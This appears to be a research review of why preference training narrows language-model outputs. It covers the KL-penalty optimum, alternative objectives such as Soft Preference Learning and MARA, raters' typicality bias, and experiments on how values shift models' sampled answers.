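With 60% of raters preferring A and β = 0.01, option B would appear about once in 400 quadrillion requests, though its probability would never reach zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal model keeps a non-zero probability for everything the reference model can produce, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion is correct if collapse means a probability of exactly zero.

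### Majorities that take nearly everything

Slocum and colleagues treat preference training as a kind of election. Their version of the solution replaces the reward with p(y), the share of people who like answer y best:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p(y)^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to sum to one. With more than two answers, the formula holds only if people's choices fit an extension of the Bradley-Terry model.

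In one of their examples, 55% of people think the best way to reduce income inequality is a higher minimum wage, 20% choose education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all four options equal probability, the trained model would choose the minimum wage in more than 99.99% of its answers. An option with a clear lead over each of the others would dominate like this even without a majority.

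The researchers attribute the problem to the KL penalty, which combines two different terms:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π − cross-entropy of π with π_ref

The entropy term rewards spreading probability over many answers, and the cross-entropy term penalises answers that the reference model rarely gives. Because β multiplies both, a developer who lowers β to let the model improve on the reference also weakens the entropy term, which is the only part of the objective that favours variety.

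Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the cross-entropy. The solution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) p(y)^(1/α)

In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, setting α to 0.1 is the same as standard training, and the model gives A 98% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and α = 1 brings it back to 60%. The ratio α/β works like a temperature applied to complete answers instead of to each token. Raising it flattens the distribution over answers without changing which one is most probable.

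Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with Soft Preference Learning and with DPO, and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings. When they also tried DPO with sampling rules that exclude very unlikely tokens, Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off in six.

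The models also wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Both published DPO stories are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. With α/β = 2, one story is about Dr. Alanna and her mother and the other is about Dr. Emma Hughes and her younger sister, though the relative is seriously ill in both. The stances in the model's answers to 60 political statements also varied more at this setting than with standard DPO.

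Extra variety helped most on difficult problems that the model could try many times. The model trained with DPO found a correct answer within 128 tries for 48.8% of the hardest school mathematics problems in the test. Raising its temperature to 1.1 increased this to 54.1%, and Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 1.1 reached 58.3%. With α/β = 1.2, the figure dropped to 43.1%, below standard DPO. DPO also did better on problems of medium difficulty.

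These results show that a different objective can produce more variety, but they don't prove that the KL penalty caused the original loss of variety, because flattening a model's distribution makes its answers more varied whatever narrowed them. The researchers' test of confidence is more direct evidence. On multiple-choice questions, the DPO model's probabilities matched its accuracy less closely than did those of the fine-tuned model it started from, as one would expect if preference training exaggerates small leads. However, these questions supply the options, so the model doesn't have to propose any.

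It is not always desirable for a model to give each answer as often as raters chose it. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the datasets they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If 40% of raters chose a worse answer by mistake, a model that gives it 40% of the time has learned their mistakes. Exaggerating the majority's preference then works like a majority vote and improves the answers. When the disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, the same exaggeration hides a minority view.

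### The reference model's influence

So far, we have assumed that the reference model is equally likely to produce each option, which is rarely true in practice. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reference model's bias distorts the result even when β = 1 and the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

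Xiao and colleagues give the example of a population that prefers apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, while a model favours apples by 90% to 10%. With β = 1, this would happen if the reference model already chose apples about 79% of the time. Its odds of 3.86 to 1 are multiplied by the population's odds of 2.33 to 1, which gives 9 to 1. In the extreme form, which they call "preference collapse", the model practically ignores a minority preference. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad mathematical family does not remove the bias.

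The researchers generated two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model. For both Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer was often vastly more probable than the other. A likely reason is length, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. The reward models' preferences between the two answers were much more even.

This comparison is more informative about exact texts than about ideas. Any exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability, even if it expresses the model's most common idea.

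Xiao and colleagues propose removing the reference model from the objective, so that each answer's probability depends only on its reward:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

To make the model's probabilities match the preferences, the objective can include a bonus R(π) that depends only on the answer's probability, π. At the best solution, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer, where r is the answer's reward. For the probabilities to match the preferences, r must equal log π plus a constant. Together, these conditions give R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the solution. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the new objective is the average reward plus the entropy, with the entropy given a weight of exactly 1.

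In practice, this made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible two-token answers, nearly all of them nonsense. If one sensible answer scores 10 points higher than every other, it is about 22,000 times as likely as any single nonsense answer, but the nonsense answers together are still more than 100,000 times as likely as the sensible one. The reference model keeps the text readable, although it also introduces a bias.

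A second version therefore applies the new bonus only to text that is reasonably probable under the reference model, and keeps the KL penalty for everything else. The researchers measured how far each model's relative preference between two answers differed from the reward model's. Switching from standard RLHF to this version reduced the gap from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

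However, the answers generally became less varied. In the best OPT result, entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.71, while average length roughly doubled. The change brought the model closer to the reward model's preferences but didn't widen the range of answers users get, so the result is better evidence for the account of bias than for a remedy for narrowing.

### When several answers earn the same reward

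GX-Chen and colleagues ask what a perfect training run would produce, and argue that under common settings the target itself is narrow. Better optimisation or more computing power would then bring a model closer to a narrow result. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers in the ideal model, in which Z cancels:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The answer that is more common in the reference model starts with an advantage, which a difference in reward can increase or overcome. In one simulation, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one had a reward of 1. The two were equally likely when β was about 0.13, and the familiar answer was more likely at higher values and less likely at lower ones. Both answers stay common only within a narrow range of β, so changing β mostly changes which one dominates.

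If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β has no effect on the ratio. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by one correct method 15 times as often as by another. Training can remove the wrong answers, but the ideal trained model still uses the first method 15 times as often as the second, however weak the penalty is.

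The researchers' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives extra reward to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. The developer sets a reward threshold for a good answer. Among the answers that pass, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z, and each good answer then gets the reward

r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

The solution adds a reward that cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely. With β = 0.1, the rarer method in the 15-to-1 example needs a bonus of only about 0.27.

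GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to give a random number, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned the full reward. With the standard objective, all but one run ended up giving the same answer almost every time. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often.

The standard runs do not fit the formula well, though. The rewards were equal, so the ideal model should keep the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, but the rest settled on 2, and no solution of the objective can favour 2 when the starting model favours 1. Something in the training process must have added to the collapse. Perhaps an answer that happened to come up more often early on received more reinforcement, which made it more common still.

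In a test on open-ended chat requests with a smaller Qwen model, two standard reinforcement learning methods only slightly reduced the average number of distinct answers per prompt, from 4.01 before training to 3.96 and 3.88. MARA raised it to 4.14 with the usual KL penalty and 4.62 with a reversed form of it, and a separate reward model also scored its answers higher. But variety measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 with every method, including MARA. The researchers' web summary of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) describes MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality, which is true for only some of these measures.

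MARA has also been used to train models that design drug molecules. These models produced slightly more unique high-scoring molecules than models trained with the standard method, but the molecules did not cover a clearly wider range of chemical structures.

### Different ideas of the right spread

The three proposed objectives have different ideal models. The table shows how often each ideal model would give A if the reference model gives A 80% of the time, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1.

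| Objective | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF or DPO | 99.6% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | 94% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 63% |
| Xiao and colleagues' preference matching | 60% |
| MARA, if A and B both pass the threshold | 50% |

Preference matching reproduces the raters' division of opinion, so a view that 5% of them hold would remain rare. MARA gives every answer above the threshold the same probability, which suits a request to name a US state or a choice between two working plans. On a contested question, it would make a fringe view as likely as a common one if both scored above the threshold. The choice of threshold also matters a lot, because an answer just below it gets no bonus.

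The studies also disagree about whether the KL penalty causes collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as counteracting it. The formula supports this where answers differ in reward, because without a penalty the best strategy is to give only the highest-scoring answer, even if just 51% of raters prefer it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it, so that rare successes count for more.

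If the reference model already favours one option, the penalty helps preserve that imbalance. *SAGE*, a method for training reasoning models, changes what the penalty ties the model to and encourages less common lines of reasoning where several look plausible. It keeps some penalty of this kind because a model trained without one can learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

### How closely real training follows the formula

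Xiao and colleagues state that their results assume the model can represent any distribution of answers and that training finds the best one. Neither assumption is quite true of a real model. The same parameters produce answers to every request, so a change that suits one request affects others. Developers also stop training early, partly because training on the reward for too long leads the model to exploit the reward model's errors. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the bias but does not remove it, because training is still moving towards a biased target.

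Olmo 3's answers still varied after DPO, which also suggests that models stop well short of the extreme. If every small reward gap had its full effect at the β values that Slocum and colleagues describe, the answers to a request would probably be almost identical. Either training ended long before the gaps had their full effect, or many of the different answers had nearly equal rewards.

DPO can also favour an answer more strongly than the raters do as a group. The 60/40 calculation assumes that the data record how many people prefer each answer. If only one person judges a pair, the recorded preference is unanimous. Fitting that judgement perfectly would require an infinite reward gap, and only early stopping and the model's tendency to treat similar pairs alike keep the gap from growing without limit.

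The formula cannot explain narrowing during supervised fine-tuning, because it takes the reference model as given. If fine-tuning produces a model that outputs "California" 95% of the time, and raters like every correct state equally, the ideal model after preference training still outputs "California" 95% of the time. On contested questions, most of the narrowing in Olmo 3's Instruct line came before DPO, so the objective can account for only the smaller narrowing that followed.

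## Why raters' labels favour familiar options

Preference training exaggerates small differences in reward, so the source of those differences matters. In a paper first posted in October 2025 and later accepted at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Zhang and colleagues argue that when two answers are equally good, raters tend to prefer the one that seems more familiar. They call this tendency typicality bias and present it as a basic cause of mode collapse.

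People come to like things more after repeated exposure, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. They also tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and they examine a claim less critically if it fits what they already believe.

### The model and its test

Zhang and colleagues divide an answer's reward into two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α log π_base(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness, π_base(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The paper also adds a term that has no effect because it is the same for every answer to a request. The base model's probability is used as a measure of familiarity because a model learns in pretraining which texts are common. If α is 0.5 and two answers are equally useful but one is twice as probable under the base model, the more probable answer's reward is about 0.35 higher. Under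 the Bradley-Terry model, 59% of raters would then choose it.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a set of about 37,000 rated answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues built it at the chip company NVIDIA (*HelpSteer*, 2023). One of the company's models wrote four answers to each prompt, and about 200 people in the United States rated each answer separately, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

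Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They found that the answer with the higher average log-probability per token usually had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that led by one standard deviation in log-probability would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

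### From a slight bias to a dominant option

If the reference model is the base model, putting the two-part reward into the formula for the ideal trained model gives

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally useful answers, so it cancels when they are compared. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent is above 1 whenever α is positive. With α = 0.57, it is 1.57 if β = 1 and 6.7 if β = 0.1. The table shows the result for three equally useful options.

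| Option | Base model | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 59% | 97% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 14% | 0.2% |

With equal rewards, the shares would stay at 50, 30 and 20%, but raters prefer familiar text, so the rewards are unequal even though the options are equally useful. A more accurate reward model would not help, because Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, and that such effects persist as the amount of preference data grows.

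These percentages show the direction and form of the effect, but they don't predict its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer had 100 tokens, a difference in the average would be a hundredth of the difference in the total. The exponent at β = 0.1 would then be about 1.06, and the three shares would be 51, 30 and 19%. The same estimate can therefore imply almost complete collapse or almost none, depending on which log-probability it is applied to.

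The exponent also applies to the probability of each exact text, so the number of ways an idea can be worded matters. Suppose the base model gives one idea a probability of 60%, divided equally among ten wordings, and another idea 40%, all in a single stock phrase. With an exponent of 2, the second idea would make up 82% of the trained model's answers. Typicality bias could thus favour a stock phrase over an idea that the base model proposes more often.

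The reference model has usually already had supervised fine-tuning. In that case, the formula multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. The bias still favours familiar text, but it acts on whatever variety remains after fine-tuning.

### Familiarity or quality

The estimate of α measures a bias only if the paired answers are equally useful apart from their familiarity. Equal correctness does not guarantee this. Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if it includes all the relevant facts without errors, so two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity.

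Clarity is especially hard to separate from familiarity in this test. Across the dataset, coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63. Wang and colleagues measured the coherence of their own models' answers by perplexity under a base model, taking lower perplexity to mean a more coherent answer. Apart from scale, that is nearly the same quantity that Zhang and colleagues use for familiarity. Raters who preferred clear answers to muddled ones would therefore produce a positive α even if they had no preference for familiar ones. HelpSteer includes separate ratings for coherence and verbosity, so Zhang and colleagues could have held both fixed, but the regressions they report adjust only for correctness.

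Length may also contribute. Models become more predictable as they write, so a longer answer may get a higher average log-probability per token. Raters who like detail would then appear to like familiar text. In HelpSteer, verbosity correlated with helpfulness at 0.26.

A later dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (2024), makes length a less likely explanation. Its helpfulness ratings correlated only weakly with length (0.08) and verbosity (0.06), yet base models still tended to give the preferred answer a higher probability. Helpfulness correlated more strongly with coherence (0.50), so coherence could still explain part of that tendency.

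The formula has its strongest effect when many options are equally good, but most of the evidence for α probably comes from tasks where that is less common. Only about a tenth of HelpSteer's prompts were requests for brainstorming, and many others included a text to summarise, rewrite or extract information from.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, show how hard it is to separate familiarity from quality. They tried to pair stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the story less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but it also damaged some stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but some of the less predictable ones did not make sense either.

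The two researchers read eight of these pairs without knowing how each story was produced. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Eight pairs are too few to estimate an effect, and four of them were deliberately extreme. But the pairs show that someone can choose predictable text for a good reason, and Zhang and colleagues' test would count that choice as bias.

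### Other datasets and AI raters

Zhang and colleagues checked four other preference datasets with five base models. For 2,500 pairs from each dataset, they counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Chance would give 50%.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Agreement across five base models |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
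| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

The paper describes the agreement as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but the lowest figure is 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error for 2,500 pairs. These pairs were not matched for correctness or any other quality. Base models learn mostly from text that makes sense, so they would probably favour the better answer more than half the time even if raters had no bias. The check shows that preferred answers tend to be more probable, but it is weaker evidence of bias than the matched test.

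The UltraFeedback result matters because GPT-4 has not had the experiences that psychologists use to explain people's liking for the familiar. It may have learned the preference from human writing or from its own preference training. Or it may just be responding to quality, as the base models may be.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared AI and human verdicts on the same pairs of chatbot answers, which partly controls for quality. Most models preferred answers with lower perplexity, and four of the six in the main comparison did so more strongly than people. For most models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. If human raters have a typicality bias, replacing them with AI raters like these could make that bias worse.

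Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar association in *Who Judges Matters*, in which four families of open models judged one another's answers. Judges gave more support to answers to which they assigned higher probability, even after the researchers controlled for measured quality, style and length. Judges also favoured answers from their own family by 6.7 percentage points, and controlling for probability reduced this estimate by 61%. The researchers present this reduction as descriptive and do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

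The association has limits. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, a judge's preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own programming answers when they compared only the most predictable ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that familiarity was not a substantial cause of self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selected material and the judges' severity. The last two results are evidence that familiarity does not fully explain why models favour their own work, which is a narrower question than whether they favour familiar text.

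Preference training could also create a feedback loop. If it made a model a more biased judge, and developers used that model's labels to train the next one, each generation could be narrower than the last. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the first step by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. The models' own stories became more predictable. But when asked which of two stories was better, the models did not clearly choose the more predictable one more often as training progressed. No estimated increase reached one percentage point, though the study could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

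Familiarity is unlikely to be the only thing that breaks ties when AI models do the labelling. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer (2026) had models choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities when neither was clearly better. The models had strong, repeatable preferences about features such as length, alphabetical order, popularity and sound, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could radically change those preferences.

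No other team appears to have published a new estimate of α from human labels. Zhang and colleagues infer the collapse from their formula. They did not compare a model trained on ordinary labels with one trained on labels with the bias removed, which would test the causal claim directly. Preference labels probably contain some typicality bias, but its size and its share of the narrowing are unknown. A bias in preference pairs also cannot directly explain the narrowing that came before DPO in Olmo 3.

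### Disvalued or merely unfamiliar

An option can become rare because raters thought it was worse, or because it was less familiar than an equally good alternative. Both cases can produce identical data. Suppose a base model advises the tenant with the leaking roof to write to the landlord in 50% of its answers and to request a council inspection in 20%. For simplicity, assume each option is always worded the same way.

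In the first case, raters have no typicality bias, and 63% of them prefer the letter because they think it is more useful. In the second, raters find the two options equally useful, but a bias of α = 0.57 leads 63% of them to choose the letter anyway. Both cases produce the same labels and therefore the same reward model. With β = 0.1, the ideal trained model in both cases suggests the letter about 460 times for every time it suggests an inspection.

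A model may omit inspections because raters judged them to be worse, rightly or wrongly, or because raters chose a more familiar option without making that judgement. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, because they record only what raters chose, not why. A researcher would need other evidence, such as ratings from housing advisers who know both procedures well, or records of which one gets roofs repaired. Rewriting both options in equally plain language would also help, but raters might still find the idea of an inspection unfamiliar.

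The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. People understand the risks of a familiar procedure, which is a sensible reason to prefer it. Someone who enjoys a familiar kind of joke is not making a mistake either. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, familiarity is separate from usefulness, but for one person with one request it may be part of what makes an answer useful. The problem arises when a model gives the same familiar answer to everyone.

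Raters and reward models can also penalise an option for how it is presented. The five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) all preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that expressed doubt. Adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An unusual plan often needs a caveat, which could make it lose to a routine plan even if raters knew both well and valued them equally.

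## How values affect which options come to mind

A tenant with a leaking roof could offer to buy the building or move abroad, but she will probably never consider either. People weigh only a few of the things they could do, and researchers call those few the consideration set. Phillips, Morris and Cushman argue in *How We Know What Not to Think* (2019) that an option's likelihood and its value both affect whether it enters this set. If so, value influences a decision twice, first when options come to mind and again when the person chooses among them.

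If language models behave similarly, their default options would be biased towards what is good or proper as well as what is common. Typicality bias is only a bias towards the familiar, so a bias towards the ideal would be a separate cause of narrow option sets.

### An experiment with an invented activity

*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on 1,200 people using a made-up activity called flubbing. Each participant saw 100 amounts of flubbing, in minutes, each with a health grade. For some participants the grades rose with the amount, from D− below 20 minutes to A+ above 80. For others they fell, and for the rest the best grade was at 50 minutes. Participants then reported the first amount that came to mind and estimated the average.

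*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), which later adapted this experiment for language models, summarises the human results. When high or low amounts had the best grades, people's first number differed clearly from their estimate of the average, towards the better grades. When the best grade was at 50 minutes, the two numbers were almost the same. Participants knew about flubbing only from the experiment, so they had no earlier habits or memories to draw on.

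The formula that best fitted the answers multiplies how common an amount is by an exponential of its value:

P(x) ∝ μ(x) exp(v(x))

Here μ(x) is the frequency of amount x and v(x) is its value. An amount that is a tenth as frequent as another comes to mind just as often if its value is higher by ln 10, or about 2.3.

This has the same form as the ideal result of preference training with β = 1, with frequency in place of the reference model's probability and value in place of reward. People and models may still arrive at their options in different ways.

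The formula also implies that the answers should move towards the ideal without becoming less varied. If the amounts follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and value rises by k with each extra minute, the product is another bell curve with the same standard deviation and a mean of m + ks².

People also answered questions about 39 real quantities. For daily hours of television, they put the average at 3.38 and the ideal at 1.63, and gave 2.87 as a sample. By a count of the published figures, the sample was on the same side of the average as the ideal for 28 of the 39 quantities. One exception was the percentage of middle-school pupils who are bullied, where they put the average at 17.6 and the ideal at 0.8, and gave 19.5 as a sample.

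Results for real quantities are weaker evidence than those for flubbing, because many real quantities have skewed distributions. If nine drivers get no parking tickets in a year and a tenth gets ten, the average is one, but nine of the ten drivers are below it, and so is the ideal. Someone who pictured a driver at random would therefore usually give a number below the average, in the direction of the ideal, even if values had no influence.

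Bringing an option to mind and choosing it may also involve different kinds of value, as Morris and colleagues claim in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (2021). If the same is true of language models, that is another reason not to infer what they would propose from what they choose.

### The same questions for GPT-4

Sivaprasad and colleagues ask a model three things about a quantity, each in a separate conversation: the average A, the ideal I and a sample S. They measure the shift towards the ideal as

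α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign is +1 if the ideal is below the average and −1 if it is above, so α is positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. For television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, so α is 0.11. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal gives a scale on which the average is 0, the ideal is 1 and the television sample is only 0.07.

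The paper's appendix lists GPT-4's answers for 36 of the quantities from the human study. Here are five, with people's answers for comparison.

| Quantity | People: average, ideal, sample | GPT-4: average, ideal, sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 3.38, 1.63, 2.87 | 3.36, 1.85, 3.25 |
| Calories a day | 2,226, 1,900, 1,859 | 2,400, 2,000, 3.7 |
| Minutes on social media a day | 60.6, 35.4, 59.1 | 144, 30, 3.05 |
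| Hours of sleep a night | 6.69, 7.84, 7.32 | 7.40, 7.70, 3.20 |
| Computer crashes a week | 3.07, 0.12, 1.14 | 0.55, 0, 3.80 |

GPT-4's samples have little to do with the questions. Thirty-two of the 36 are between 2 and 6, including the 3.7 calories. With the temperature at zero, every sample in the corresponding table is between 2 and 4. GPT-4 also gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 of the 36 quantities. When the average is large and the ideal is zero, any small number counts as a shift towards the ideal. The calorie answer scores about 6 on the normalised scale, which would mean it had shifted six times the distance from the average to the ideal.

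GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 quantities. A program that answered 3 to every question would have been on the ideal side for 26. Where a small number and the ideal are in opposite directions from the average, as with sleep and crashes, GPT-4 usually gave the small number. This test therefore provides no evidence that the ideal influences GPT-4's samples. The pattern looks more like the preference for particular numbers that other researchers have found when they ask post-trained models for random ones.

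The same problem affects the researchers' comparison of GPT-4 with people. The normalised shifts of the two had a correlation of −0.02 across these quantities, and the researchers conclude that the model's values do not match human ones. But shifts that come from answering "about 3" contain almost no information about values. The stated ideals are better evidence, and many are similar, such as 2,000 and 1,900 calories. GPT-4's ideals are often stricter, though. For example, people's ideal rate of underage drinking among high-school students was 13.7%, while GPT-4's was zero.

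### Reversing the grades

The experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is much stronger. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave each model 100 values for hours of glubbing, each with a grade, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. In one version more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a control version the best grades went to values near the mean. The model then picked a sample number of hours. The researchers ran each version 100 times, and the table shows the average sample.

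| Model | Low hours graded best | Middle graded best | High hours graded best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |

A habit of giving small numbers cannot explain the GPT-4 row, because the control answers are at the mean and the answers go up or down when the grades reverse. Random grades or no grades produced no significant shift. In a larger version, the researchers raised the mean in steps of 100 up to 845 and moved the best grade to eight positions for each mean. The samples consistently shifted towards the number with the best grade.

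Mistral and Mixtral, however, shifted as predicted only when high hours were graded best. When low hours were graded best, they still answered slightly above the mean, whereas the theory predicts answers below it. Mixtral's difference was statistically significant, as the appendix notes.

The stories around the numbers also differed, although the researchers write that they kept the rest of the prompt the same. In the full prompts, the version favouring high hours included health benefits and doctors' advice to glub as much as possible. The version favouring low hours described glubbing as safe "for a few minutes every week", with serious risks beyond that. This phrase hints at a quantity as well as a value, which may help explain why GPT-4's answer moved down by 8.5 hours but up by only 1.8. A model could also reasonably infer that people follow medical advice, in which case its lower answer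 would be a prediction about behaviour.

Another possible explanation is that models took "pick a sample" as a request for a good number. The researchers tried ten other wordings, including one that asked for the first number that came to mind. When the prompt told GPT-4 to make sure its sample followed the distribution, its samples still averaged 42.9 when low hours were graded best and 47.8 when high hours were graded best. When the prompt explicitly said not to go higher than was likely, the average was still 47.0, compared with a reported mean of 44.5. The effect is smaller with some wordings but does not depend on one ambiguous phrase.

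The models could report the mean of the list accurately, which Sivaprasad and colleagues take as evidence that the shifted samples were not errors. However, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that instruction tuning damages a model's ability to draw varied answers across separate calls, even when the model can describe the right distribution. If so, the shifted samples could be errors even though the models reported the mean accurately.

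That failure alone could not make the answers follow the grades, but it may explain why they varied so little. GPT-3.5's samples had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 hours, compared with 15 in the list it was given. The formula for human answers predicts a shift with no loss of spread, but GPT-3.5's answers both shifted and narrowed. Llama 2 7B's answers did not narrow, with standard deviations of 18 to 25 hours, but their average still fell to 36.8 hours when low numbers of hours had the best grades.

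The glubbing experiment shows that values can affect a model's default answer, but the prompt supplied those values. To find out whether models apply their own ideals, researchers have to ask about things the models already know.

### Five hundred real quantities

Sivaprasad and colleagues did this with 500 quantities in ten areas, including health, schools, technology and travel. This time the sample prompt was a complete question, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day, and did not ask for the first number that came to mind. They asked GPT-4 each question ten times and averaged the answers. After they dropped failed prompts and quantities for which the average equalled the ideal, GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side for 304 of 444 quantities, or 68%.

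The 15 models tested included five pairs of base and post-trained Llama models. The table gives the share of samples on the ideal side, where 50% means no lean.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

The researchers conclude that the pull towards the ideal grows with model size and with RLHF or instruction tuning, and that it seems to begin in pretraining. The base models average 12 points above 50% and the post-trained ones nearly 19, so about two-thirds of the pull was present before post-training. It is unknown how much of the rest came from preference training. The trend with size holds within each Llama family, but GPT-4 scored lower than the post-trained Llama 3 8B.

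A larger or post-trained model could also score higher just by giving fewer muddled answers. Suppose 80% of a model's sensible answers are on the ideal side, while its muddled answers fall on either side equally often. If half its answers are muddled, 65% of all its answers are on the ideal side. If training removes the muddled answers, that share rises to 80%, even though the sensible answers are no more likely to be on the ideal side than before.

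The right baseline may not be 50% either. The list includes graffiti incidents, parking tickets and stray animals, whose distributions are probably as skewed as the one in the ticket example above. Both the typical and ideal values of such quantities are below the average, so even a model that sampled perfectly from the real world might score well above 50%.

The complete questions may have stopped GPT-4 from answering "about 3" to everything, but the headline percentages do not rule out that it did so, because they combine quantities whose ideal is above the average with those whose ideal is below it. If samples shifted upwards for exercise and books as reliably as they shifted downwards for sugary drinks, neither a tendency to give small answers nor an uneven mix of quantities could easily explain the result.

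A test in which GPT-4 played a doctor gives a little of this evidence. The model estimated how many weeks a patient with four given symptoms would need to recover. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its estimate was on the same side of the average as the ideal. The estimates ranged from 2 to 12 weeks and roughly followed the averages, so the habit of giving small numbers does not explain this result. The estimate was also above the average in all four published cases where the ideal was above it. For skin sores, numbness, muscle weakness and eye problems, the average was 8.5 weeks, the ideal 9.2 and the estimate 8.9.

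Four cases are very few, and some of the other shifts may come from rounding. In two cases, GPT-4 gave 12.5 weeks as the average and 12 weeks as both the ideal and its answer. Where the lean is real, it could do harm, because a hospital that used these answers to plan its beds would often expect patients to leave sooner than they do.

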